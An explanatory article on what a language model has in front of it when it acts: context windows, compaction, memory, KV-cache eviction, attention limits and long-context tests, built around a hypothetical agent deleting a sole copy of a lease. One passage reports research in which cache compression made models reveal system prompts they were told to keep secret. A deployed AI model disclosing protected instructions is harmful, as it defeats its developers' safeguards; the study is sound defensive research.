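# What an AI system could take into account when it acted, and how its past decisions are reviewed

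## What a language model has in front of it when it acts

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it computes how probable each possible next fragment is. The software around it picks one fragment, adds it to the passage and runs the model again, until the output is complete. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work this way, and so do AI agents. Some of an agent's output consists of commands, such as to open a file, search the web or send a payment. The software carries out each command and adds the result to the model's input as more text. An agent can take hundreds of these steps on one task, and some of them can't be undone.

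When someone reviews a step that turned out badly, whether the system should have acted differently depends on what it could take into account at that moment. A model produces each output using only the numbers fixed during training and the text in front of it. That text changes from step to step and often differs from the session as the user remembers it.

### Tokens, weights and the window

Models read and write text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. A short word can be a single token, while a long one breaks into several.

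The weights are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. They encode grammar, general knowledge, programming languages and habits of conduct. They contain nothing about the conversation a user had this morning, and little or nothing about events after the training data ends. OpenAI's specification page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model's cutoff date as April 30, 2026.

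Everything particular to the task therefore has to come in through the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can process for one output, counting what it reads and what it writes. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a page in the documentation for the Claude models, compares the window to a "working memory", though unlike a person's, it does not carry over from one moment to the next. OpenAI's *Conversation state* calls each request for text "independent and stateless", so a developer who wants the model to continue a conversation has to supply the earlier messages again. Google's *Manage application history* likewise leaves it to the application to store the history and select what goes with each call. A chat of twenty exchanges consists of at least twenty separate calls, usually with a longer input each time, even though it looks continuous on the screen.

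Two features of current services carry earlier text or computation over between calls, but neither gives the model any memory of text that its input lacks. OpenAI lets a developer send only the newest message with a reference to the previous response. Its servers then add the earlier text back to the input, and OpenAI bills all the earlier input tokens again. Providers also save computation by keeping the KV cache between calls. This cache holds the keys and values of earlier tokens, which the model's attention reads while it writes the next one. It derives entirely from text already in the input, and Anthropic points out that cached text still occupies the context window; caching only changes the price.

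The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs its tools and selects what to keep or drop. The decision context is the exact text the model had for one particular output, as distinct from everything anyone said or logged in the session.

Many current models have large context windows. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists a window of 1 million tokens for each of its four current models (Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) and 200,000 for several older ones. The four current models can output at most 128,000 tokens. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with up to 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Smaller windows remain in use. Google's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists 262,144 tokens for a model whose weights Google publishes for anyone to run.

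Agents that read files and program output all day reach even a million-token limit, which is 600,000 to 800,000 words by Google's ratio. Developers also have reasons to stay well below it. Long inputs cost more (OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens), and Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows. Many harnesses start cutting text long before the window is full.

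### What fills a decision context

In a typical agent the input contains some or all of the following:

- the system prompt, which holds the developer's general instructions on behaviour and format;
- descriptions of the tools the model may call;
- the conversation so far, with the user's messages and the model's replies;
- tool results, such as the contents of a file or the output of a test;
- retrieved passages, which a search has picked out of a larger collection;
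- memory files, notes that the system saved in earlier sessions;
- earlier reasoning, the working that many models write before an answer or action.

The user's own words are usually a very small part of what a language model has in front of it. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* itemises an example session in which a user asks Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to fix a login bug. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, the project's instruction file 1,800 and the notes from past sessions 680. With smaller items, about 7,850 tokens are in place before the user types the request, which is 45 tokens long. The agent then reads four files totalling 6,900 tokens, but the user's terminal shows only one line for each, naming the file. By the end, the context holds about 22,000 tokens, of which the user's two requests make up 85. The figures are representative rather than measured,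 but they show why a user's impression of a session is a poor guide to what the model was working from.

Whether the input includes earlier reasoning depends on the model. According to Anthropic, the service by default keeps past reasoning in the input for Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and for Sonnet 4.6 and later Sonnet models. For earlier Opus and Sonnet models, it removes that reasoning once the user sends a new message. An older model's input can therefore include a decision it made without the reasoning behind it.

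Some of the text a model reads comes from neither the user nor the developer. For certain Claude models, the service inserts a notice of how many tokens remain after each tool call. This could plausibly affect how thoroughly a model keeps working as space runs low, but a reviewer who has only the messages that people wrote would not see it.

### How the harness changes the text

The crudest way to make room is truncation, which drops text from one end, usually the oldest. Chat applications can do this on a "first in, first out" basis, as Anthropic says its own can. They then drop the opening of a long chat first, which is where users tend to state their conditions. Developers who call a model directly now have more protection. Anthropic's service rejects an input that exceeds the window, and an earlier edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* said that Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards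 return an error "rather than silently truncating".

Most of the text an agent accumulates comes from tools, so many harnesses clear old tool results and leave the conversation alone. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a scheme that, by default, starts clearing when the input passes 100,000 tokens. The service keeps the three most recent tool calls with their results and replaces each older result with a placeholder that marks the removal. The older calls stay visible, so the model can still tell that it opened a certain file but no longer has the contents. Anthropic reasons that the model doesn't need an old result once it has processed it. This is true of a file that mattered only for the step at hand, but a file can also contain a detail that becomes relevant only thirty steps later. Because the clearing happens on the server, the developer's copy of the history stays complete and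 can include text that the model no longer had when it acted.

Compaction goes further and replaces the older part of a session with a shorter version, usually a summary that a model writes, so that work can continue. Anthropic's *Compaction* explains that the service detects when the input has passed a threshold, has the model summarise the conversation, puts the summary in a marked block, and from then on drops every message before that block. The default summary prompt in Anthropic's developer kit asks for the user's request and constraints, the work done so far, discoveries, next steps, and any promises made to the user. The summary can therefore keep what matters, provided the model recognises its importance when writing. Anthropic calls compaction less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey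 of agents with lasting memory, similarly notes that condensed memories can lose the exact identifier or date that a later action needs and still score well on tests of overall recall.

How compaction was done matters to anyone reconstructing a decision. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes variants in which the developer chooses when to compact and keeps the latest turns word for word, so the summary covers only older ones. OpenAI returns the summary in encrypted form, "not intended to be human-interpretable", so a reviewer who has it still cannot read what the model was working from. Compaction can also change which actions are open to the model. OpenAI's server preserves the descriptions of tools that a developer added partway through when it compacts automatically, but if the developer triggers compaction, those descriptions are dropped unless the developer supplies them again.

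A standing instruction is a rule given during a session that stays in force, such as "do not delete anything until I confirm". Whether it survives compaction depends on where it is written. If the user types it into the conversation, it survives only if the summary includes it. If it is in the project's main instruction file, Anthropic explains that Claude Code reloads it from disk after every compaction. A rule that applies only to certain files is lost at compaction and returns when the agent next reads a matching file.

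Memory files work around the limits of the context window by storing text outside it. The model writes notes with a tool, and Anthropic's service warns it to save important material when text is about to be cleared from the window. The notes affect the model only if they are loaded back into the window. At the start of a session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its notes, whichever comes first, and the agent sees anything further down only if it opens the file. Ding and colleagues describe how a stale note can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the note as expired.

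Retrieval is similar, except that the store may hold millions of documents. The harness searches them for passages that match the current request and places the best matches in the input. The model doesn't get the rest of the documents those passages came from, or any relevant passages that ranked just below the cutoff.

The main agent can also delegate part of the work to a sub-agent, which is a separate run of a model with its own context window. In Anthropic's illustration, the sub-agent gets a 120-token task description, reads 6,100 tokens of files and returns a 420-token report. The main agent receives the report but not the files. The sub-agent starts without the conversation, so a standing instruction from the user reaches it only if the main agent includes it in the task description or the harness loads it from an instruction file.

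### A worked token budget

Compaction abruptly changes what a model has in front of it. For example, an agent might have a window of 200,000 tokens, with 15,000 occupied by the system prompt, tool descriptions and other fixed material. Every step (a command, its result, some reasoning) adds 4,000. The harness compacts when the window is 90 per cent full, at 180,000 tokens. UK AISI's *Compaction* gives the same fraction as the default in Inspect, the software the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test models.

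After *n* steps the context holds 15,000 + 4,000*n* tokens. That is 179,000 at step 41, just under the threshold, and 183,000 at step 42, so compaction starts after step 42. By then the steps have produced 168,000 tokens, or roughly 100,000 to 134,000 words. If the summary that replaces them is 2,000 tokens long, it has about 1,200 to 1,600 words, or 1.2 per cent of the original length. At step 42 the model could consult every line of every file it had opened, but at step 43 it has 17,000 tokens in front of it and only what the summary mentions of those files.

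The next compaction comes 41 steps later, after step 83, and the model writes the new summary from the old one plus the recent steps. A detail from step 5 is lost unless both summaries include it. If the second summary is also 2,000 tokens long, it is about 0.6 per cent as long as the 332,000 tokens it represents. A larger window delays compaction but does not make it less severe. With a million-token window and the same settings, compaction would start after step 222, and a 2,000-token summary would be about 0.2 per cent as long as the 888,000 tokens it replaced.

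Compaction ratios vary in practice. In an Anthropic example, compaction reduces a history of nearly 100,000 tokens to 2,000 or 3,000, while the simulated Claude Code session assumes a summary 12 per cent as long as the conversation. A reviewer cannot work out when compaction took place from the arithmetic alone, because the software can miscount tokens. Anthropic documents a case where its developer kit counts 334,400 tokens after a web search, although the true context may be only 63,000, and so compacts far too early.

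### Four reasons a fact may fail to change an output

People tend to describe all of this as the AI forgetting. *AI amnesia* (Kumari, 2026), a newspaper explainer, distinguishes between lapses in conversation that happen because the application did not provide the earlier information and those that happen because the model failed to use information it had. A review of a decision needs finer distinctions, which an invented case can illustrate.

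A property firm asks an agent to free up space on its shared drive. The agent deletes a folder called "old scans", which turns out to have held the only copy of a signed lease. The deletion looks the same in each of the four versions below.

| Reason | The fact about the lease | Where the fault lies | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never supplied: the fact never entered the context | The office manager knew of it, but no text that reached the model mentioned it | The choice of input, by the user, the harness or a search | Supply the fact, or make the agent check folders for sole copies before it deletes them |
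| Removed: the fact was in the context and dropped out | The agent read it in an index file at step 5, and the summary after step 42 left it out | The rules for clearing and compaction | Exempt the index from clearing, ask for such facts in the summary, or save them in a file that the harness reloads |
| Unused: the fact was there without effect | The index was in the decision context word for word and made the deletion no less likely | The model's handling of its input | Shorten the input, state the fact next to the decision, change the model, or block the deletion in software |
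| Outweighed: the fact had an effect that other considerations overcame | The index made the deletion less likely, but the manager's order to clear everything older than five years prevailed | The order of priorities, in the instructions or in the model's training | State which rule takes precedence, or require a person's confirmation |

A firm that misdiagnoses the failure may spend money on the wrong repair. A larger context window does not help if nobody mentioned the lease, and a better model cannot restore an index entry that the harness removed. If the manager's order outweighed the fact, repeating the fact may not change the result. Who is responsible also depends on the cause, and could be the person who gave the task, the firm that built the harness, or the developer that trained the model. When the order outweighed the fact, the system may not be at fault if the order was clear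 and the manager had the authority to give it.

When a fact was absent, whether never supplied or removed, the reviewer also has to ask whether it was within reach, meaning that the system could have fetched it with its tools. An index file still on the drive was within reach if the agent could open files, but a lease known only to the manager was not if the agent had no means of asking her. Whether the agent should have looked for a fact within reach depends on whether the decision context gave it a reason to. An agent with web search can reach a large part of everything ever published, and no sensible standard would require it to consult all of that before deleting a folder. The harness's methods of removing material differ in whether they leave the model a reason to look. Clearing leaves the old command and a placeholder, from which the model can tell that it once read an index and no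 longer has the contents, whereas a summary that omits the index may leave no trace that there was anything to reread.

A fact is always classified relative to one particular output. Suppose a sub-agent had opened the index and reported only that "old scans" was large and untouched since 2019. The lease would have been in the sub-agent's decision context when it wrote the report. The fact would never have been supplied to the main agent, which gave the command to delete, though it was within reach.

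It is hardest to tell whether the index entry was unused or outweighed, because in both cases the entry was in the decision context and the agent deleted the folder. Removing the entry from a copy of the context and running the model again may not help, since the agent might delete the folder in both runs. Removing the competing consideration, the manager's order to delete the folder, is more informative. If the agent keeps the folder when only the order is removed, but deletes it when the entry is removed too, the entry counted in favor of keeping the folder and the order outweighed it. If the agent deletes the folder without the order, whether or not the entry is present, the entry was probably unused.

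## What theory says a model can use from a long input

A language model can fail to use a fact in the decision context partly because of the arithmetic it applies to its input, and researchers have proved several limits on what that arithmetic can do. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which information passes from one token to another only through an operation called attention.

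### The attention formula

A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer treats each token separately. If a lease mentioned near the start of a session affects a command written near the end, attention must have carried the information there. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes

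Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token. The head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to give the token a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys determine which tokens match, and values hold the content that a match passes on. The product QKᵀ gives a score to every pair of query and key. Each score is divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, so that scores don't grow just because the keys are longer. Softmax then converts one token's scores into weights. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights are all positive and add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. In models that write from left to right, a token's query is compared only with its own key and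 those of earlier tokens.

### Dilution

Because the weights add up to 1, every extra token takes a share from the others. Suppose a query meets n tokens, the relevant one has the highest score, s, and this exceeds every other score by at most D. The relevant token adds e^s to the total, and each of the other n − 1 tokens adds at least e^(s−D). The weight on the relevant token is therefore at most

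e^s / (e^s + (n − 1)e^(s−D)) = e^D / (e^D + n − 1)

If D is 8, e^D is about 2,981, and the relevant token's weight is at most 0.75 among 1,000 tokens, 0.029 among 100,000 and 0.003 among a million. To keep half the weight, the token needs a lead of at least ln(n − 1), which is 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) and *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) both derive this logarithmic requirement, and the latter argues that it is hard to meet with fixed model parameters.

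How much this matters depends on how large D is in real models. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports the spread between the highest and lowest score in each head of two small Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, when given about 4,000 tokens of program code. The spread averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger, but individual heads ranged from 0.09 to 32.7. The table applies the bound to some of these spreads, assuming they would stay the same on longer inputs.

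| Spread D | Most weight on one token of 1,000 | Of 100,000 | Of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (average head, Gemma 2B) | 0.23 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| 14.8 (widest head, Gemma 2B) | 0.9996 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The average attention head in Gemma 2B could put at most about 7 per cent of its weight on one token, even at the test's length of 4,000 tokens, while the widest head could still pick out one token from a million.

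Veličković and colleagues also trained a network with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set, using sets of up to 16 items. It was right 98.6 per cent of the time on sets of 16, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384. Guessing would score about 10 per cent. The attention weights were sharply concentrated on small sets but spread out on large ones.

The result is much less limiting for a full-sized model, which has many heads in each of many layers. It may be enough for one head to have a wide spread of scores. The head with the widest spread in Gemma 7B could in principle keep 99 per cent of its weight on one token among more than a trillion. A fact also usually covers several tokens, whose weights add up. Depth helps because each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector rather than overwriting it, so a fact that one layer misses remains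 available to the next, whose matrices can widen the spread again. Still, with a finite vocabulary, there is always some input length at which every head that looks across the whole input spreads its weight arbitrarily thinly, however many layers the model has. Dispersion in one layer can also hasten it in the next, since averaged vectors resemble one another and produce similar scores. But the theorem guarantees only that such a length exists, and it may be far beyond any context window in use.

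Designers can also change the formula, for example by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the input length. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) justifies this mathematically for one family of models. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) reports that models with a length-dependent softmax retrieved key information reasonably accurately from inputs up to ten times as long as those in training. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) examines another option, replacing softmax with a function that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero.

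Analysts have disagreed about how fast attention scores need to grow as the input gets longer. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace the disagreement to different assumptions about how many competing tokens score close to the top. If so, the number of tokens alone is a poor measure of difficulty. An agent would probably have more trouble attending to the right draft among forty drafts of the same contract than to a single contract among a lot of unrelated code.

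### Joining two facts

Some questions require a model to find one fact and use it to look up another. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) considers a prompt that lists each person's mother, then each mother's profession, and finally asks for the profession of John's mother. The model has to look up John's mother, Helen, and then Helen's profession, doctor. A single layer would have to do both lookups at once. The query at the token "John" can match the sentence that names his mother, but not the one that gives Helen's profession, because nothing in John's vector refers to Helen yet.

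The proof turns this into a problem about three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has the question. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier messages but can't talk to each other. Grace tells him "Helen". Faye doesn't know which name he needs, so she has to send enough for him to reconstruct her entire list. With n names and n possible professions, there are n^n possible lists, so specifying one takes n log₂ n bits.

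An attention layer lets Faye pass on much less information than that. A head's output is a weighted average, so Faye's sentences affect it only through the weighted sum of their values, which is d numbers, and the sum of their weights, which is one number. With H heads and p bits per number, the layer receives H(d + 1)p bits from Faye, however long the list is. Peng and colleagues conclude that if H(d + 1)p < n log n, the layer can't answer all such questions correctly. Over random lists and questions, its error rate is at least R / (3n log n), where R is the shortfall, n log n − H(d + 1)p.

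For a layer with 64 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 132,096 bits. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate until each list has nearly 10,000 entries. At 20,000 entries, the layer must get at least 18 per cent of questions wrong. Real models also have dozens of layers. With two layers, the first can add Helen to John's vector and the second can look up her profession. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their argument does not work for multiple layers. They give a separate argument for any number of layers, which covers tasks such as deciding whether a chain of permitted steps connects two states. That argument relies on an unproven conjecture in complexity theory and applies only to sufficiently large instances.

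Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a limit without relying on a conjecture. For any fixed number of layers L, they define a task of L successive lookups that a small model with L + 1 layers can do but a model with L layers can't, unless it is large relative to the prompt. The limit applies when Hdp is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is now the length of the prompt. For two layers with the 64 heads above, that requires a prompt of at least 2^4352 tokens, a number with more than 1,300 digits. The theorem shows that depth matters in principle, but it places no practical limit on any model in use.

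Written reasoning relaxes these bounds because it puts intermediate results into the input. Once a model has written "John's mother is Helen", the name is a token with its own query, and the next step is a single lookup. Chen, Peng and Wu prove that even one small layer can do L successive lookups if it writes out L steps. But Peng and colleagues show that for long enough chains, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of n / (Hdp). Written reasoning also doesn't fix dilution by itself. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* proves that later tokens can't pass on much of a fact unless one of the reasoning tokens has already given it appreciable weight. A reviewer therefore can't infer from the length of a reasoning trace that the model recovered what it needed from the input.

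### Models with a fixed-size state

A transformer keeps a key and a value for every token it has read. Some other designs, such as the state-space model Mamba, keep only a fixed-size state, updated after each token. This greatly reduces the compute and memory needed for long inputs, but the state has to hold anything the model will need later. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) use a counting argument to prove that this limits how much text such a model can copy. Two texts that lead to the same state lead to the same output, so a model that can copy every text of a given length needs a different state for each one. If the state has at least one bit too few to distinguish them all, the model will copy more than half of random texts of that length incorrectly.

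The limit isn't necessarily severe. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that a state of just 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. But a model may not learn to use that room. Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and fixed-state models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens, then tested them on longer ones. The fixed-state models' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually. Among models already trained on ordinary text, Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book placed in the prompt, even though the Mamba models were better at predicting text in general. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) extends the function-composition bound to state-space layers.

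The decision context can therefore include more than a fixed-state model had available when it produced its output. The model processed the whole text, but only its state remained at that point.

Transformers avoid this loss, but retaining every token doesn't guarantee that they can use it. The copying method that Jelassi and colleagues construct for transformers finds its place by matching the last few tokens against the earlier text, and in their tests copying failed when long sequences recurred in the text. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves a related limit for a class of idealised transformers that work at every length. When such a model reads 2N tokens, its computations in the second half can use only C log N bits of information from the first half, where C is a constant for that model, so it can't check whether the two halves are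 identical.

### What the cache costs

Keeping every token available takes a great deal of memory. An illustrative model might have 80 layers, with 8 key-value heads in each, keys and values of 128 numbers, and 2 bytes (16 bits) per number. Each token then adds

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

to the KV cache, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. That is about 0.33 MB a token, or 328 GB for a million tokens. The figure would be much higher if designers didn't already let several query heads share one key-value head. For a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, Chatterjee (2026), in *PACE*, puts the cache at 147 GB for a million tokens. The model's own weights, roughly 8 billion numbers, take about 16 GB at the same precision. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) likewise states that the cache outweighs the weights of most models at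 that length. And a server needs a separate cache for each unrelated session that it runs at the same time.

Operators therefore compress the cache, which *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold* (2026) describes as standard for long inputs. They can store each number in fewer bits, or evict entries by deleting the keys and values of some tokens. *KV-Rescue* (2026) describes the usual eviction procedure, in which the software scores each entry's importance, keeps the highest-scoring entries up to a fixed budget and computes attention over only those. Later steps can't use a deleted entry unless the system recomputes or retrieves it.

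The methods use different measures of importance. StreamingLLM goes by position, keeping the first few tokens of the input and the most recent ones, and deleting everything between. The first few, called attention sinks, matter because many attention heads put much of their weight on them regardless of the text, probably because the weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing is relevant. Models tend to break down without them. H2O keeps a recent stretch along with "heavy hitters", the tokens that have received the most attention so far. SnapKV goes by how much attention earlier tokens receive from the last few tokens of the prompt.

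H2O and SnapKV both rate a token by the attention it has already received. A standing instruction not to delete anything without confirmation might receive hardly any attention during thirty steps of reading files and then matter a great deal at the next. *AvoKV-E* (2026) notes more generally that an entry can contain important content even if its attention pattern makes it look unimportant. *MemDecay* (2026) observes that existing methods also apply the same rule to the whole input, without distinguishing system instructions from tool output.

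### Instructions lost from the cache

Developers of cache compression methods have mostly checked that the model still predicts text well or runs faster. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) found no earlier work that measured whether a model's safety behaviour survived compression. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested whether models still followed instructions. They ran five eviction methods on Llama3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, using 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. As they deleted more of the cache, the models kept following some instructions but soon ignored others.

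In a second experiment, the system prompt contained an order not to disclose the instructions, followed by a task. Chen, Geh and colleagues compressed the prompt's cache and asked the model to repeat its instructions. Under several compression methods, the models began to reveal the prompt at compression levels where they still did the task well. StreamingLLM and SnapKV in particular had deleted far more of the secrecy order than of the task. At the highest levels the leaks became less complete, but only because the models had lost the text by then. Putting the secrecy order last shifted much of the damage to the task. When the researchers made each method delete the same fraction of both instructions, the combined score for doing the task and keeping the secret improved for all five methods, though very little for some. The tests covered two fairly small models and prompts compressed in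 advance, so they don't establish how often this happens while an agent is running.

Chatterjee comes closer to that situation. In sessions of 100,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B read the definitions for a small fee-calculating program, then many files of other code, and finally had to write functions that would work only if it used the definitions. The server kept 2,048 tokens in the cache, a very tight budget of about 2 per cent. With H2O, the model passed 42 per cent of the hidden tests, and it often failed because it had lost details such as the rounding rule. With SnapKV, in a separate set of sessions, it passed 3 per cent and produced well-formed code with invented names. It passed every test in a short session with no eviction. Chatterjee was testing these methods against his own, though he fixed the criteria for the main comparison in advance. His method uses the agent's plan to decide what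 to keep, and with it the model passed 97 per cent.

Chatterjee found that accuracy fell from 93 to 64 per cent as the definitions moved from 2,000 to 90,000 tokens back, even when the server kept over 99 per cent of the needed tokens and left them at their original positions. The model's answers nearly always contained the right facts but misapplied them more often as the distance grew. Chatterjee attributes the drop to the way the model encodes distance between tokens, since accuracy recovered when he renumbered the kept tokens to bring them closer.

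Eviction leaves no mark in a transcript because, unlike compaction and the clearing of tool results, it happens inside the serving software and alters no text. Even a perfect copy of the decision context would include the lost instruction. By the definitions used so far, a reviewer would have to class the instruction as unused, although what happened is closer to removal and the fix is a server setting. The loss may also be temporary. Chatterjee points out that when an agent resends its full transcript and the server recomputes the cache, the evicted tokens silently return. An instruction could be missing at one step and back at the next, and a later replay, in which someone runs the model again on the same text, could include what the original run lacked. Saved checkpoints don't necessarily help. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) notes that one agent tool's checkpoints and replays guarantee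 nothing about the server's cache. A reviewer would need the server's own records of which cache entries it kept.

### From a class of models to one decision

The agent that deleted the only copy of a lease could have had up to 180,000 tokens in its context. With that many, a head with a spread of 8 could have given any one token of the index entry at most 1.6 per cent of its weight. The model may still have used the entry, because another head might have had a spread of 15, several of the entry's tokens might have contributed together, or an earlier layer might have copied the relevant part to somewhere more prominent. A short context wouldn't show that the entry had any effect either, since the bound is an upper limit and the actual weight can be far lower.

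The other theorems are also hard to apply to a single case. Peng and colleagues prove that a layer below a certain size must fail on some lists and questions, but not that it failed in this case. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a transformer capable of copying long texts exists, although training may not have produced one. Their counting argument can rule out that a fixed-state model kept a verbatim copy of everything it read, but almost any state has room for a single sentence about a lease. Finding out whether that sentence influenced the command to delete the folder requires measurements on the model that issued it.

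## Tests of information that is present but goes unused

To measure how often a model fails to use a fact, researchers put the fact in the input themselves. They send the model the complete text, so no harness can drop any of it, and then vary one thing at a time: where the fact stands, how long the rest of the text is, or how closely that text resembles the fact. If the model answers correctly in one arrangement and wrongly in another, removal can't explain the difference, because the fact was in the decision context both times. (Eviction from the KV cache could still interfere.)

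Such a test also needs two control runs. In one, the model gets only the passage with the fact, to check that it can answer when there is no other text. In the other, it gets no passage, to check whether it can answer from training alone.

### Where the fact stands

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each answered by a paragraph of Wikipedia. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 passages of at most 100 tokens, and only one had the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with 20 passages and in the two control runs.

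| Model | No passages | Answer first | Fifth | Tenth | Fifteenth | Last | Answer passage alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1 | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 88.3 |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 | 76.1 |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5 | 53.7 | 51.8 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 56.3 | 81.9 |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0 | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 | 83.4 |

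GPT-3.5-Turbo's results form the U-shaped curve that made the paper well known. The model did slightly worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages at all. The curve is much shallower for Claude-1.3 and MPT-30B-Instruct. Adding nineteen other passages lowered their scores far more than any change in the order did. These effects appeared in inputs of only about 3,000 tokens, the length of 20 passages. A version of GPT-3.5-Turbo with a larger context window scored almost the same.

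Liu and colleagues also ran a pure lookup test, in which the model received a list of paired random identifiers and had to return the partner of one of them. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect, but the large-window GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6 per cent when the pair was at the worst position in a list of 300. It reached 100 per cent when the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it. In these models a token can draw only on earlier tokens, so a request at the end cannot affect how the model encodes the list. An agent usually works without the request in advance. When it reads an index file at step 5, nothing in its input indicates that a deletion at step 42 will depend on one line of that file. Repeating the request did little, however, for the questions about Wikipedia passages, where the model has to understand the text and not just match a string.

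Language models do not always show the U shape. *HELMET* (2024) extended the position test to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally did best with the most recent text, and that on long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the start. Training seems to matter a good deal. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on long synthetic texts, in which the needed detail could be anywhere, greatly reduced the drop in performance for information in the middle.

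### More text, and text that resembles the fact

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) popularised that name for a decline in accuracy as a model's input grows. Chroma develops software that retrieves passages for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that short, selected inputs work better, but it published the code for its tests. Its researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and members of the Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. They planted one sentence among essays or scientific papers, asked the models about it, and added more filler without changing the sentence or the question.

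With little filler, the better models could answer even when the question shared few words or ideas with the planted sentence. Accuracy fell as the filler grew, and it fell faster for these loosely matched pairs. Chroma then added decoys. The planted sentence gave the best writing tip from a college classmate, which was to write every week, and one decoy gave a different tip from a college professor. One decoy lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger effects in longer inputs. The decoy results fit the theoretical argument that close competitors matter more than the number of tokens. All 18 models also did better when Chroma shuffled the filler's sentences into a random order, which is harder to explain.

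With decoys present, GPT models were the most likely to give a confident wrong answer, while Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 tended to reply that they could find no answer. In a test on chat histories, Claude Sonnet 4 was asked how many days there were between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. It replied that the history did not give the dates, although both dates were in it. A reviewer who finds a reply like this in a transcript should check the decision context before concluding that the fact was never supplied.

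That test had 306 questions, each in two versions. One version included the whole chat history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and the other included only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did markedly better on the short version. Letting the models reason before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap. We can't tell from this comparison why the gap exists, because the long version requires the model to find the relevant parts before it can work with them.

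### Losses when the model can find the text

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to test a model's ability to use a text separately from its ability to find it. They split short problems in arithmetic, school mathematics, general knowledge and programming into evidence and a question, then put the evidence at the start of the input, the question at the end, and unrelated essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted a single wrong character as a failure. With general-knowledge problems extended to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 perfectly. Compared with the short versions, it recited them just as well, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2 per cent lower.

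A model that can recite a passage on request might still not use it while solving the problem. Du and colleagues therefore changed the filler, first to blank space and then to masked tokens, so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three of fifty listed numbers still fell from 97 to 47 per cent, and its programming score fell from 57.3 to 7.3. Mistral-7B's programming score fell less, from 34.8 to 26.9. Diluted attention can't explain these losses, because the masked tokens received no attention. The cause may be the distance that the masked tokens still put between the evidence and the question. Chatterjee explained the drop in his own tests similarly.

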